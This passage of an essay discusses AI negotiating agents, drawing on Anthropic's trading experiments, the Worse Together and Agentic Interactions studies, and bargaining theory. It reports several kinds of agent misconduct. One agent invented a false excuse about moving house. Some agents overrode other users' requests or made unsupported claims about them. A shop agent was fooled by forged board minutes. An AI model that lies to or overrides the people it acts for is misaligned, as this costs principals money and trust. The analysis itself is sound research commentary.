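Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), an article for the Swedish news site Realtid, gives some figures for the experiment, which involved 201 employees. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half to make sure everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents scored 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing Haiku with Opus improved an agent's score by about 0.12, six times as much.

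### Is giving way a failure?

An agent that looks after everyone will sometimes pass up a book that its own principal would have preferred. That would count as conceding too much in most of the price experiments, but with books it depends on how much each reader cares.

Suppose Ana rates a novel 0.9 and a history book 0.8, while Ben rates the novel 0.7 and the history book 0.1. If Ana's agent takes the novel and Ben gets the history book, their ratings add up to 1.0. If Ana's agent takes the history book instead, the total rises to 1.5, because Ana loses 0.1 and Ben gains 0.6. By contrast, when the bike's seller came down by $10, the buyer gained exactly what the seller lost, so the concession created value only if there would have been no deal without it.

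Ana's agent has still given away something of hers. She might accept that if other agents would make similar concessions to her. Someone equally likely to be in Ana's position or Ben's would expect a rating of 0.75 if agents make such concessions and 0.5 if they don't. The concessions therefore benefit the group, and Ana's agent serves her too if she has agreed that agents should make them. If she told it to get her the best book it could, it has failed her, though only slightly.

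The agent also has to be right about what she likes. If it predicts that she would enjoy the history book almost as much but she hates history, she may lose more from its concession than Ben gains. Rankings that are wrong on 39% of pairs make such mistakes likely.

The small advantage of ruthless agents suggests that individuals lost little by cooperating. Measuring how much cooperation helped the group requires comparing whole markets whose agents were given different instructions, because the gap between two kinds of agent could be the same whether the group did well or badly overall.

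A group may do badly even when everyone in it means well. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai et al., 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four simulated settings where several users needed to share something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents stalled as the group grew, and some overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about them.

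The remedies were mostly organizational. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped when the agents shared a budget. For group orders, it helped to stop agents from ordering before they had read their messages. The separate agents may have done worse than a single agent because they knew less, rather than because they were too selfish, since a single agent hears every user's wishes directly.

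### The person who writes the prompt

Anthropic's two experiments suggest that the model matters more than the instructions. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found nearly the opposite in *Agentic Interactions*.

Researchers asked people to write instructions for agents that would negotiate the price of a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get the same car from a dealer for $22,000, so the surplus was $4,000. Each person wrote one prompt for a buyer and one for a seller, and could test them in simulated negotiations as often as they liked. Their bonus was the average surplus their agents won, divided by 1,000, so someone whose agents always split the surplus evenly would earn $2.

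The people who wrote the agents' prompts all had the same goal and the same facts about the car, yet the results varied widely. Some deals clustered at an even split, and others clustered where one side got nothing. According to Bronevetsky's (2026) notes on a talk by Imas about *Agentic Interactions*, about 73% of the variation depended on who wrote the prompts. The writers' measured characteristics, such as demographics and negotiating experience, accounted for about 17%. Changing the model made little difference.

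A comparison group negotiated over the same car without agents, and their most common result was an even split. eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets* evidently describes the same experiment, and reports even splits in about 35% of deals between people and 14% of deals between agents. eLLMo sells simulated customers and uses the study to promote them, so these figures need confirmation. If they are right, many people who would split the money evenly themselves write prompts that lead an agent to do something else.

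The gender gap also reversed when people delegated the bargaining to agents, although the agents did not know the gender of the people who wrote their prompts. The difference must have come through the wording of the prompts. Imas and colleagues use the term *machine fluency* for the skill of writing instructions that get an agent to pursue one's goal.

Anthropic acknowledges some tension between this work and its own result, but the two results can be reconciled. Anthropic tested whether one feature of the instructions, aggressiveness, changed the outcome. Imas and colleagues measured the combined effect of everything that differed between one person's prompts and another's. Two people might both ask for an aggressive agent, but only one might tell it what price to open at and when to walk away. The average effect of aggressiveness could then be close to zero even though who wrote the prompts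 mattered a great deal.

The agents also got their instructions differently. Claude collected them from Anthropic's employees in a short interview, which may have reduced differences in how well people can explain a strategy. People in the car experiment wrote a whole playbook and could revise it after seeing how it performed.

The 73% is a share of the variation in an experiment where everyone used the same model to trade the same car, so little except the prompts could vary. If half the agents had run on a much weaker model, the share explained by who wrote the prompts might well have been smaller. The real conflict with Anthropic's result is the paper's finding that better models made little difference. That conflict may depend on which models each team compared, since Anthropic compared its strongest with its smallest.

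Prompts also made a difference in the MIT competition that *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes, where every agent ran on the same model. For someone using an agent to negotiate, the safest conclusion is that a better model helps, a detailed strategy may help, and just telling the agent to be tough does very little.

### Nothing lost by waiting

These markets are in some ways more realistic than simulations, but they reveal little about patience. In Project Deal, people exchanged their goods after the trading had ended, so a seller whose agent closed a deal early handed over the item no sooner than one whose agent held out. In the car experiment, the bonus depended on the price, not on how many rounds the agents took to agree. The readers in Project Swap wanted a book for the summer, and a few more messages between agents would hardly have delayed it.

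Because delay doesn't reduce the value of a deal in these markets, both discount factors are 1, and Rubinstein's formula becomes zero divided by zero. It then predicts no particular split, so the prices can't be used to test it. The bike's $65 price is equally consistent with two patient agents and with two that favor round numbers and compromises.

Waiting did carry one risk in Project Deal, which was that another agent might buy the item first. Unlike a discount factor, this risk weakens a buyer who has rivals and strengthens a seller who has several offers, as with the ruby, even if both would be happy to wait for months. The agents could also turn to other listings, while the two parties in Rubinstein's model can bargain only with each other.

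Anthropic could add a cost of delay to such a market fairly cheaply. For a randomly chosen half of the sellers, it might deduct 5% of the proceeds for each day an item stayed unsold, and tell only those sellers' agents. Agents that accounted for the deduction should sell sooner and accept somewhat lower prices. If they sold at the same pace and price as the other sellers' agents, they would be ignoring their principals' losses. The supply-chain experiment suggests that they would respond at least partly, since stating a discount factor in the prompt changed both the speed and terms of the deals.

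### What should an agent owe its principal?

Anthropic has reportedly been asking law firms how an agent should represent someone. It wanted to learn how lawyers press a client's case while respecting that the outcome should be reasonable. The talks covered haggling over goods, disputes with customer service and pay negotiations. This account comes from Colliander's summary of an October 2026 *Financial Times* report, which was based on two people with knowledge of the talks. Anthropic would not comment.

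One idea was to have the user sign a document that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow, much like a power of attorney. That could settle Ana's case in advance, because she could say whether her agent may give up a book for someone else's benefit. She could also state her deadline and what she would lose from a delay.

Imas and colleagues point out that no prompt can cover every situation, so an agent will sometimes have to use its judgment. That judgment can be odd. In Project Deal, an agent arranging for a colleague to spend a day with a dog apologized for a slow reply by falsely claiming it had been busy moving into a new home. In a more serious negotiation, a principal might have to answer for an invention like that.

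The Project Swap report compares agents with human representatives, who work under stricter rules. American stockbrokers must seek the best available price, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. Anthropic's researchers suggest that agents may need a similar certificate, plus a test of whether they have understood their clients. The 61% agreement on books suggests that the second test could be hard.

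According to a person close to the company, Anthropic is also weighing how to make an agent suspicious enough of other agents without making it "paranoid". The shop agent in the newsroom was clearly not suspicious enough, since it accepted forged board minutes as real. But an agent that doubts everything will lose deals that both principals wanted.

The rules each company writes for its own agents don't fully cover their dealings with another company's agents. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. He asks whether a person harmed as a result could reach anyone with the authority to put it right.

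Another open question for Anthropic is how often an agent should check with its principal during a negotiation. In Project Deal, the agents never did. Asking before every deal might have prevented the purchase of the second snowboard, but the other side would have had to wait each time for a person to answer. An agent that has to check in needs to know what its principal could lose by waiting, and whether the offer will still be there afterwards.
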